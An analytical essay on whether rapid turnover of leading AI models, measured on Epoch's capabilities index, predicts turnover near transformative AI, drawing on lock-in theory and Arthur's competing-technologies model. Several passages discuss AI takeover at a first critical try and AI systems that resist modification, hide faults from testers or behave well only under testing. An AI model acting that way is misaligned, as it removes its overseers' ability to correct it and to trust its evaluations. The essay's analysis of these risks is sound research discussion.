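# Does rapid turnover in AI today predict turnover near transformative AI?

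## What is claimed about AI turnover and why it matters

AI companies often replace their best models. Since early 2024, the leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one score, has typically kept its place for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Companies also keep changing how they train their models and how they try to make them safe. Some people conclude that no early choice in AI development, including a mistake, matters very much, because something newer will soon replace it. Others agree that turnover is rapid now but think it is a poor guide to later stages, when AI will be far more powerful and the conditions behind today's turnover may have ended.

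Whether early choices last affects how much today's decisions matter. A company that adopts a poor safety method this year loses little if that method is later replaced, but if some early choices will last, the time to argue about those is now, while they are still easy to change.

### Transformative AI and the two kinds of turnover

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which a technology can meet in any of three ways. First, AI systems might do, without human help, all the work of the scientists behind some technology that sets off such a transition.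 Second, they might do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Third, an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might be the main cause of the transition.

A system can pass this test while lacking many human abilities. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than "artificial general intelligence", a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. But the industrial revolution changed how most people worked and how fast economies grew, so a very popular chatbot would not qualify. His colleague Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

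Today's turnover happens at the frontier, among the most capable AI systems at a given time. A company makes a frontier model in two stages. In the main training run, it passes an enormous quantity of text and other data through a neural network, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters (many billions of numbers) until the network predicts the data well. This takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. The second stage, post-training, is cheaper and shapes the model's skills and behaviour, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions or to refuse to help with a weapon. A company can redo post-training without repeating the main run, so a flaw that better post-training can remove costs much less to fix than one that originates in the main run.

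"Turnover" can mean two things, and arguments about it often switch between the two meanings. Leadership turnover happens when a different model or company takes the lead. Design turnover happens when new ways of building systems, training them or making them safe replace the old ones, whoever is ahead. In February 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 on Epoch's index, but the basic design stayed the same. Both companies had trained large networks of a type called transformers to predict text, and had then used human judgements of the answers to shape the models' behaviour.

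A few months earlier, by contrast, several developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) had switched to a new post-training method, and the switch made no difference to who was ahead. GPT-4 was still first, during a lead that Epoch AI puts at roughly a year, when the French company Mistral AI released a model that used the new method, direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, while the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs a second model to predict which answers people will prefer.

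The second kind of turnover is usually the one that matters for safety. If a training method leaves a dangerous flaw in models and every leading company uses that method, the lead can pass from company to company for years without anyone removing the flaw.

### What lock-in means

The contrary worry goes by the name of lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, from their report *AGI and Lock-in*. He calls it the best he knows. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if two conditions hold:

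- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability.

MacAskill concedes that the definition draws no sharp line, since "notable" and "significantly" are matters of degree. But it does separate lock-in from mere persistence. Others define lock-in by persistence itself. Stafforini and Vandermerwe, cited in the survey of definitions *What is lock-in?*, count a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. MacAskill objects to such definitions because a society might settle into a narrow range of paths that keep changing, such as an endless cycle of booms and busts. No single state would last, but the long-run outcome would be largely fixed.

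A technology can also persist without being locked in. The transformer dates from 2017 and has remained in use through nearly every change of leading model since, but nobody can say with any confidence whether the AI systems of 2080 will use it.

A short-lived AI model or political arrangement can still have large effects, because it can shape what comes after it. Suppose a company uses a flawed model to write part of the training data for its successor, and then uses the successor in the same way. Each model might last only a few months, but the flaw could be passed on to all of them. MacAskill describes a political version, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government can be confident of holding power for only ten years, but they use those ten years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure forty.

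It remains unclear how likely any of this is. Karnofsky has written a good deal about AI making societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, uses "lock-in" for an unrelated problem, people's growing dependence on AI tools and the loss of skill that comes with it.

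### Why only some replacements count as corrections

The question becomes serious if AI could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for about two decades, holds that people must get a sufficiently powerful system right on the first critical try. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, ties that phrase to the first point, if there ever is one, at which AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AI systems choose to do, rather than on the limits of what they can do.

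A company can correct a flaw by replacing the model if the model is too weak to do irreparable damage. But if the same flaw first appears in a system that can stop its developers from replacing it, rapid turnover among earlier models makes no difference. One success doesn't settle the matter either, because, as Carlsmith adds, developers may go on to build something more powerful and face another critical try, and they may not know it at the time.

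In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that a project can allow only one try even though many of its parts allow several. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but its founders get one chance at the company. France fought many engagements in 1940 but had one chance at the war. He argues that it is therefore a fallacy of composition to conclude that AI companies get many tries at the whole project because they get a new try at parts of it every few weeks.

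His case of the Viking 1 lander is more relevant to replacement. NASA's engineers would not be able to reach the probe on Mars, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help with an ageing battery, and it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers could not correct the error, and they never regained contact. An AI system that resisted modification, or hid its faults from the people testing it, would undermine the process by which companies replace bad designs in much the same way.

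Analogies of this kind show that a problem can be hard despite repeated practice, but they don't show how hard the AI problem is, and Yudkowsky's critics focus on this gap. The researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in the comments on the LessWrong copy of the essay, expects people to learn a lot about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) from experiment and trial and error. Sam Marks, quoted in the same thread, thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in conditions that are similar enough but less dangerous. Yudkowsky's defenders in the thread say that he never denied any of this, and that the question is whether developers will learn enough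 beforehand. That seems the right question, and we can't answer it from the existence of a critical try or the number of models so far.

Another commenter distinguished critical tries from time limits. A critical try is an attempt that is itself likely to prevent further attempts. An asteroid on its way to Earth sets a time limit, and if engineers work fast enough, they can send one mission, see how it went and send another. Fast turnover helps greatly with a time limit, but it helps with a critical try only beforehand, through what developers learn from the systems they discard.

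There may also be no single moment of this kind. Carlsmith considers cases in which no one AI could take over, but many AI systems, each seeking power without coordinating, could together push people aside. The time between failures then matters a great deal, because people may have contained the first failure before the second begins if the two are six months apart, but perhaps not if they are a few days apart. He also thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system is ever able to take over, which would remove the simplest form of the critical try.

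### The inference in steps

Put as an argument, the optimistic view of turnover looks like this:

1. So far, AI developers have replaced their models and methods quickly.
2. Whatever drove those replacements will still operate when AI is close to transformative.
3. So developers will replace today's choices before those choices do lasting harm.

Few people dispute premise 1, at least for leadership. The record on design is more mixed, since developers have changed some methods several times and others hardly at all. But the sceptics could accept premise 1 completely without weakening their case.

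They reject premise 2. MacAskill considers a broader form of the same reasoning, that civilisation will always be in flux because it always has been, and answers that past flux does not entail future flux. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. He also gives reasons to expect the forces behind historical change to weaken. Rulers have died without being able to fix their successors' values, and rivals, new inventions and their own mistakes have upset their plans. Advanced AI could remove several of these forces at once, for example by enforcing a constitution indefinitely and checking its successors against stored copies of the original system.

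These examples concern values and political regimes over very long periods, whereas a training method is much smaller in scope. So the essay is good evidence that we need a reason to expect past turnover to continue, but weak evidence that turnover in AI development will slow. MacAskill himself expects the variance in how valuable the future could be to fall by only about a third this century.

Premise 2 is also vague about when "close to transformative" is. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) points out that AI may transform the world in several steps, with the early ones changing who has power and what people can do about the later ones. On one path it describes, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement. Whatever drives turnover now might then continue until just before AI becomes transformative and stop abruptly. On another, AI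 speeds up the whole economy first, and people learn by trial and error to handle AI agents of roughly human ability before the most rapid improvement begins. The second path leaves much more room for correction. The essay does not call it clearly wrong to focus on the first path, but it argues that the case for doing so is weak, partly because technological progress rarely comes in large jumps.

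Even if premise 2 is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because companies could keep overtaking each other right up to a critical try with newer models that all have the same flaw. The argument also needs the forces behind turnover to change designs faster than the danger grows. Most defenders would say that this is what they meant by premise 2, so the disagreement is again about that premise.

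The disagreement is mostly about causes. Turnover needs rivals with enough compute to catch up, and it needs changes of method to be easy enough that a company will make them while under pressure to ship. Either condition could fail on its own. People who expect the present pace to last need to explain why both conditions will hold, while those who expect it to end need to say which will fail first and roughly when.

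## How fast AI turns over today, counted by model, company and method

The seven-week figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI recalculates as new test results come in. Some of the lead changes behind the figure are so narrow that a recalculation can undo them.

### How Epoch scores a model

Companies test their models on different benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), and a benchmark stops being useful once every good model scores near 100%. Epoch therefore borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The score we should expect of the model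 on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score rises from there. Epoch compares two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI scores therefore separate models near 145 sharply, but they barely separate models that are all far above or all far below that level.

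Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores and not release dates, company names or training compute. The equation determines only how far apart the models are, so Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A model gets a score only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%.

Because Epoch estimates all the scores jointly, a new result for one model can shift the scores of others. In November 2026 Epoch also switched to a Bayesian method that gives better-justified ranges for each score and lets it estimate how likely one model is to be better than another (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026).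 But a point can matter, because on Epoch's figures from September 2026, four of the 17 models that took the record after GPT-4 did so by less than that.

Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new method has a weakness at the top of the scale. No finite capability gives a perfect score in the equation, so Epoch lowers anything above 99.9% to 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a perfect score taken alone then implies a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty. With a ceiling of 99%, it would imply about 22. The choice of ceiling affects the strongest models most because they get the most perfect scores.

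Epoch AI warns that companies may report only their flattering results, and that they can train models to do well on particular tests. It runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which helps with selective reporting but does little about training for the tests.

### The record by model and by company

The lead passed from one model to another 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. GPT-4 had led for a year, and the next longest run was a little over three months, by OpenAI's o1.

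Turnover is slower when counted by company from Epoch AI's table of scored models. In eight of the 17 changes of leader, one OpenAI model replaced another, and the other nine moved the lead between companies. Two of the eight new OpenAI leaders, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, were versions of o3 and GPT-5 that use more computing on each answer, and they beat the ordinary versions by less than half a point.

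The table below joins Epoch's September figures to its later announcements and counts days from release dates.

| Company in the lead | From | Days | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
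| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 86 | Claude Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 67 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 8, then level with OpenAI | Claude Fable 5.2 |

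From February 2024 to November 2026, a company's median spell in the lead was about eleven weeks, but the spells varied widely in length. OpenAI led for about three-quarters of that period, including an unbroken spell from April to November 2025 during which the top model changed three times.

Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have ever held the record. xAI's Grok 4 missed it by 0.6 points in July 2025. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

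The last three months of the series were the busiest. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave it 166 points against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 two days earlier, so it may have held the record for those two days. By October, Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 against Astra's 169, the largest jump in the record since o1 in December 2024. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable 5.2 on the index, as the newsletter writer Zvi noted in *AI #195*. The two companies were level in early December, when Zvi, in *AI #197*, still called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

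Fable 5.2 and the first GPT-6 Astra bring the total to 19 changes of model, 11 of them between companies. This count leaves out the tie and Fable 5.1's possible two days.

These totals depend on which edition of the index one uses. Fable 5.1 had 164 points in Lee's figures and 166 in October, while Astra went from 166 to 169. Revisions can also change who was ahead. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro 153.99 points and GPT-5.2, on a very high reasoning setting, 152.03. By September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had 153.06, GPT-5.2 had 153.31 and GPT-5.2 Pro had 155.07. Google kept its lead when GPT-5.2 appeared in December 2025 according to the earlier scores, but lost it after 23 days according to the later ones.

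Epoch's September table also gives a 90% interval for nearly every score. In 15 of the 17 changes, the new leader's interval overlapped the old leader's. The exceptions were o1-mini and o1, both in late 2024. Models with overlapping intervals may still differ in ability, and the overall rise from 126 points to 174 isn't in doubt. But for most changes we can't confidently say when the lead changed, or sometimes whether it did.

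The leader can also depend on the index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs an index based on its own choice of benchmarks. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) placed Google first in late October 2026, although Google had not led the ECI for most of a year. Fable 5.2 soon overtook Carbon on this index too, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By 18 November Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was third, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The top model changes often on both indices, but in 2026 Google led only the Artificial Analysis index.

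### The record by method

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. A company makes a reasoning model by taking a network it has already trained to predict text and adding a great deal of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model works through problems step by step, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and the training reinforces the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers.

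The method went from its first release to standard practice in under six months as rivals copied it. The Chinese company DeepSeek and Google released reasoning models in January 2025, and Anthropic did so in February. Epoch finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without the method. For simplicity, Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (late February 2025) as a reasoning model.

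The spread of reasoning models is the best recent example of fast design turnover. The method made models much better, and competing companies adopted it within months without being forced to. But it is the only change of that size in the period. Since o1-mini, 14 more models have taken the record, and all of them have been reasoning models. The companies have surely changed their training many times since then, for instance by giving reinforcement learning a larger share of the compute, but outsiders can rarely tell when such changes happened or how fundamental they were.

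The documents released with new models give little evidence of how fast training methods change. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on testing and safety, with each major release. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the card's summary of Fable 5.2's training and earlier versions of that summary. The method may have stabilized, or Anthropic may just describe it in very general terms. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also the same underlying model with different safeguards, so counting new names overstates the number of new models.

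The transformer and large-scale pretraining (the main training run on text) have lasted throughout. Zvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI was still publishing evidence of better pretraining in November 2026.

Safety training has changed more often, usually because companies added to their existing methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was the usual starting point. In December 2022 Anthropic described constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and AI judgements replace some human ones. Direct preference optimisation followed in 2023. In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which teaches a reasoning model the text of its safety rules and trains it to think about them before it answers.

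All of these are forms of post-training in which a model learns from a person's or another model's judgments of its answers. If training on such judgments teaches models to look good to the judge instead of being honest, that flaw could survive every one of these changes of method, because they all keep a judge. A list of new techniques is therefore weak evidence that developers are replacing the part of training that could cause the flaw.

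The published rules for how models should behave change faster than the training does. OpenAI issued the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and revised it several times in 2025. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in May 2023, which was mostly a list of short principles, and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer text that explains the reasons behind them.

A company can rewrite such a document in weeks, and doing so is a real correction if the old rules required the wrong behaviour. But the company still has to train its models to follow the new rules, and a better document doesn't help if a model has learned something other than what its makers wrote down.

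### What buyers do

Firms that use AI have good reason to avoid long commitments to one model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released between 9 and 18 November, and Anthropic promises only that it won't retire Fable 5.2 before November 2027. Avoiding long commitments is also fairly easy, because customers typically pay by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word, and can move their work elsewhere without breaking a contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Fable 5.2 through their cloud services.

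Google's releases show the risk of committing to a model too early. Gemini 4 Carbon went on general sale on 10 November at half price until the end of the month. Google released Neon eight days later, and it matched Carbon's score on the Artificial Analysis index at less than half of Carbon's standard cost per task. From December, a firm that had built its software tightly around Carbon would have had to pay about twice as much as for Neon or rebuild the software.

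Buyers don't follow the rankings week by week, though. Zvi, who tries most of the major releases, was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5 in December because he found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become less useful in some ways despite its intelligence. A new leader may also change little about what work a firm can hand over to AI. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work and concluded that AI could not yet do its staff's jobs. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra then topped the index, but Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

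Customers can switch between AI models easily, which keeps pressure on the company that is behind and contributes to turnover in leadership. Easy switching has much less effect on how models are designed. A firm that moves from one company's reasoning model to another's changes its supplier and the price it pays, but the new model is made in much the same way.

### What the public record misses

All the dates so far are release dates, and companies choose when to release. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that partner organisations were by then already using it to find and fix bugs, ahead of any public release. Mythos Preview doesn't appear in Epoch's September table, which shows OpenAI leading continuously from December 2025 to June 2026. OpenAI may therefore have led only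 among public models that spring.

The clearest evidence of models being held back comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR investigated Anthropic with unusual access and published its findings in November 2026. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models have been improving than before. Adding recent internal models raised that estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace. METR's figure concerned a system it called Model 4, while Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released a few days later, was a variant of Model 3. Anthropic was thus already using a successor when it released the model that set the public record. Zvi thinks the two are reasonably close in ability, so the gap at that moment may have been small.

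It isn't clear which way this biases the count of reigns. If every company holds its models back for about the same time, the public series is the internal one with a delay. If the leading company holds its models back longer than its rivals do, the race looks closer in public than it is. Companies can also time a release to answer a competitor's. OpenAI can't have built GPT-6.2 Astra in the eight days after Fable 5.2 appeared, so it must have had the model nearly ready. Fable 5.2's eight days alone at the top are therefore better evidence about the two companies' release schedules than about how quickly OpenAI can catch up.

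Some models are now released only to certain users. Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon first while only selected users had access to it, OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations. For safety, the period when only the company uses a model matters most. A company can run a flawed model on its own research and code for months before anyone outside tests it, and a rival's better public model does not take it out of use during that time.

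### Which turnover the inference needs

The optimistic inference depends on developers replacing flawed designs, and the switch to reasoning models is the one strong example on record. Companies switched because the new method made their models much more capable, and any company that refused would have fallen behind within a few months. A safety flaw that doesn't hurt performance creates no such pressure. If fixing it reduces capability, competition may even push companies to keep it.

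Companies have a commercial reason to fix flaws that hurt performance, such as ignoring instructions or inventing facts, because customers complain about them. It is less clear that companies will fix flaws that customers can't see or don't mind, such as a tendency to behave well only under testing. The count of leading models doesn't measure how quickly companies replace the methods that produce those flaws.

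The seven-week median is therefore a poor starting point for predicting turnover near transformative AI, and it describes even present turnover poorly. The basic way of training models changes over years, and it has had only one large change since 2023, which is hardly enough to estimate a rate.

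## When a past rate of change is a guide to the future

People who expect rapid turnover to continue because it has been rapid so far are extrapolating. This often works, but it depends on the causes of the past rate staying the same. An insurer can predict next year's house fires in a large country from the last ten years' figures because people go on cooking, smoking and overloading sockets at much the same rate. Ten years of peacetime figures would not be a reliable basis for predicting house fires during a war.

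The record of AI turnover covers less than three years, during which several well-funded companies competed and governments did not stop companies from releasing models. If only one company can afford to compete, or if governments block releases, we can infer little from this record about what would follow.

People's expectations can also change the conditions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises scenarios in which AI gradually erodes human control for extrapolating present trends and assuming that people's attitudes won't change. He argues that the belief that a technological threshold is near could cause major social disruption even before anyone reaches it. He is writing about society in general and doesn't discuss how often companies replace models. But if governments and companies came to believe that transformative AI was a year away, they would probably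 behave differently than they did in 2025.

### Must the wheel stop?

MacAskill uses the analogy of a roulette wheel to answer people who expect history to keep changing because it always has. In the same Forethought essay, he describes a ball that rolls up and down hills and finally comes to rest in a valley.

His logic is right, but we know that a roulette wheel will stop because friction slows it and nobody pushes it again. Investors and rival companies keep pushing AI development. To apply the analogy to AI, we would need to know what would slow its development as friction slows the wheel.

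MacAskill suggests that flux could end because discovery runs out. As a society approaches "technological maturity", the point at which it has discovered essentially everything it could, new inventions become rarer and stop upsetting the existing order. That may well be right in the very long run, but AI could become transformative long before then, and MacAskill himself expects it to set off an explosion of new technology first. The analogy is a good reason to think that flux can end, but not that it will end at about the time AI becomes transformative.

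The comparison with a roulette wheel may also be misleading about warning signs. The ball slows down before it settles, so an observer can see that it is about to stop, but some processes stop without slowing down first.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur described such a process in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Economists usually cite the 1989 version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Half of them, type R, prefer A for their own reasons, and the other half, type S, prefer B.

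Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience and improve it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier buyers of each technology, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R (a_R greater than b_R) | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S (b_S greater than a_S) | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

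Each earlier buyer of a technology adds r to its value for a type R buyer and s to its value for a type S buyer. Let d be A's lead, n_A − n_B. While d is small, every buyer follows their own preference, so d is equally likely to rise or fall by one. But a type S buyer will choose A once A's lead is greater than (b_S − a_S)/s, because A's popularity then outweighs the buyer's own preference. Likewise, a type R buyer will choose B once B's lead is greater than (a_R − b_R)/r.

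Beyond either of these points, both types buy the same technology. Its lead grows with every purchase, which gives the next buyer more reason to choose it. Arthur calls the two points absorbing barriers and shows that the lead will reach one of them with probability one.

Which technology wins is partly luck. Suppose A wins if its lead reaches a, and B wins if its lead reaches b. Every toss is fair, so A's average lead at the end is zero, counting B's leads as negative. If P is the chance that A wins, then P·a − (1 − P)·b = 0, which gives P = b/(a + b). If A needs a lead of five and B needs ten, A wins two times in three.

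An online account, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, also gives the odds when one type of buyer is more common. If 55% of buyers prefer A and both technologies need a lead of five to take the whole market, A wins about 73% of the time and the less popular technology wins the rest.

A short run shows how this looks to someone watching the market. Suppose each buyer's preference is worth 4.5 points and each earlier buyer adds one point, so that a lead of five wins the market. The first 29 buyers might choose as follows:

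A BBB AAAA BBB AA BBBB AAAAA B AAA B AA

| After buyer | Who is ahead | Lead changes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A by 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B by 1 | 1 |
| 7 | A by 1 | 2 |
| 11 | B by 1 | 3 |
| 13 | A by 1 | 4 |
| 15 | B by 1 | 5 |
| 21 | A by 1 | 6 |
| 29 | A by 5 | 6, and no more |

The lead does not change in the hundred purchases after buyer 21, because every buyer after the 29th chooses A. An observer extrapolating from the six lead changes in the first 21 purchases would have predicted nearly 30 more.

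The number of past lead changes would not have helped the observer predict whether there would be another. A technology that has just taken the lead is one purchase ahead, and it has a one in five chance of getting five ahead, which wins the market, before falling back to level. If it falls back, the two technologies are equally likely to lead next. Every lead change, whether it is the first or the sixth, therefore has a one in three chance of being the last. More generally, if a lead of N wins the market, the chance is 2/(N + 1).

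Nobody knows how large a lead a technology needs to win, but frequent lead changes are still some evidence that the required lead is large. Six or more lead changes are about six times as likely when a technology needs a lead of 20 to win as when it needs a lead of five. A long record of turnover should therefore make us more confident that lock-in isn't close, provided the required lead stays the same.

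But the barriers can move. In the example above, if each earlier buyer came to add two points instead of one, a technology that happened to be three ahead at that moment would take the market, although the same lead had mattered little the day before. If AI's growing power makes being ahead more useful, evidence from before the change will make the barriers look further away than they are.

Arthur also considers cases without increasing returns. If popularity makes no difference, the lead drifts indefinitely and no technology wins. The past rate of lead changes is still a poor guide, because leads tend to grow and changes become rarer. Four times as many purchases produce only about twice as many lead changes. If popularity makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power becomes more expensive because builders have used up the best dam sites, buyers switch to whichever technology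 is behind. The lead then stays within limits and changes hands at a steady rate.

Only the last of these three cases justifies simple extrapolation. So we need to know whether being ahead in AI makes it easier or harder to stay ahead. Followers can copy what the leader has shown to be possible, but the leader has more revenue and better models to help with its research.

Arthur's model is also a poor description of competition for AI customers, because its buyers choose once and can't switch, whereas a firm can move its work from one AI model to another in days. Even so, some online markets where switching was easy have settled on a leader. The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* gives the examples of Google, which beat Yahoo and AltaVista, and Facebook, which beat Myspace.

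The model fits the choice of design better. Companies have adapted their chips, software and engineers' skills to the transformer, and each improvement makes the next project more likely to use a transformer too. In *Should attention be all we need* (2022), Fishman and Hancox-Li discuss "spiking" networks, whose artificial neurons respond only when their inputs change, as biological ones do. Researchers have proposed these networks since the 1990s. They use less energy but never caught on, largely because they are hard to run on standard hardware.

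The same history shows that a dominant design can be replaced. Around 2015, deep neural networks marginalized most other methods in research on language and images. Within a few years, transformers replaced the leading types of network, including the convolutional networks that had dominated image recognition. Fishman and Hancox-Li think it possible, or even likely, that something else will eventually replace the transformer as the method that unifies the field.

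Arthur concludes that a small subsidy can decide which of two competing technologies wins while neither is far ahead, but after lock-in only a large one will move buyers. If AI does have increasing returns, choices would therefore matter most during the early period of rapid lead changes, which is the opposite of the optimistic inference.

### How often markets get stuck with a bad choice

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists who have disputed this literature for decades, accept that early choices can last. They deny that markets often get stuck with a worse product that someone could have avoided. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three claims that they think other writers run together:

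- An early choice lasts but does no harm. Arthur mentions that the hands of a clock in Florence cathedral, from 1433, turned anticlockwise, and that after about 1550 all clocks went the other way. Nobody is worse off.
- An early choice lasts and people later regret it, but nobody could have known better at the time.
- An early choice lasts and is worse than an alternative that people knew about and could feasibly have had.

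Only an avoidable mistake is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it needs unusual conditions. Arthur gives an example in which the first buyer gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and is eventually better. Each buyer takes A, so nobody discovers B's advantage. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if buyers know the payoffs and expect enough others to follow, they will all choose B. If nobody knows the payoffs, choosing A is not an avoidable mistake, because that would require someone to know that B is better and fail to profit from it.

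They add that ownership usually gives someone the incentive. Suppose A and B are towns, each owned by a different landowner, that become more attractive as more firms move in. With Arthur's payoffs and a hundred firms, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them, while B's owner could spend up to 2,090. B's owner can therefore outbid A's and make up for B's slow start.

Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the home video recorder. Sony began selling its Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977 RCA began selling machines that used the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours when Betamax could record for two. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, so Sony's early lead had not locked in the market. Liebowitz and Margolis find that the formats were almost equal except in playing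 time, which buyers cared about most, though many people remember Betamax as the better machine.

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) later wrote in *Path Dependence* that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes have no empirical support in private markets, and that less is known outside them. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, describes Doug Puffert's history of railway gauges as a middle position between theirs and that of Paul David, who made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. A reviewer Klein quotes concludes from the book that railway builders lacked perfect foresight, but knew that an early lead could reinforce itself and tried to use this to establish the gauge they preferred.

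This objection is weaker for AI than it first looks. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the winner is usually the right one, not that it will soon lose its place. VHS dominated home video for about two decades. Someone could accept their argument and still expect turnover in AI to slow sharply.

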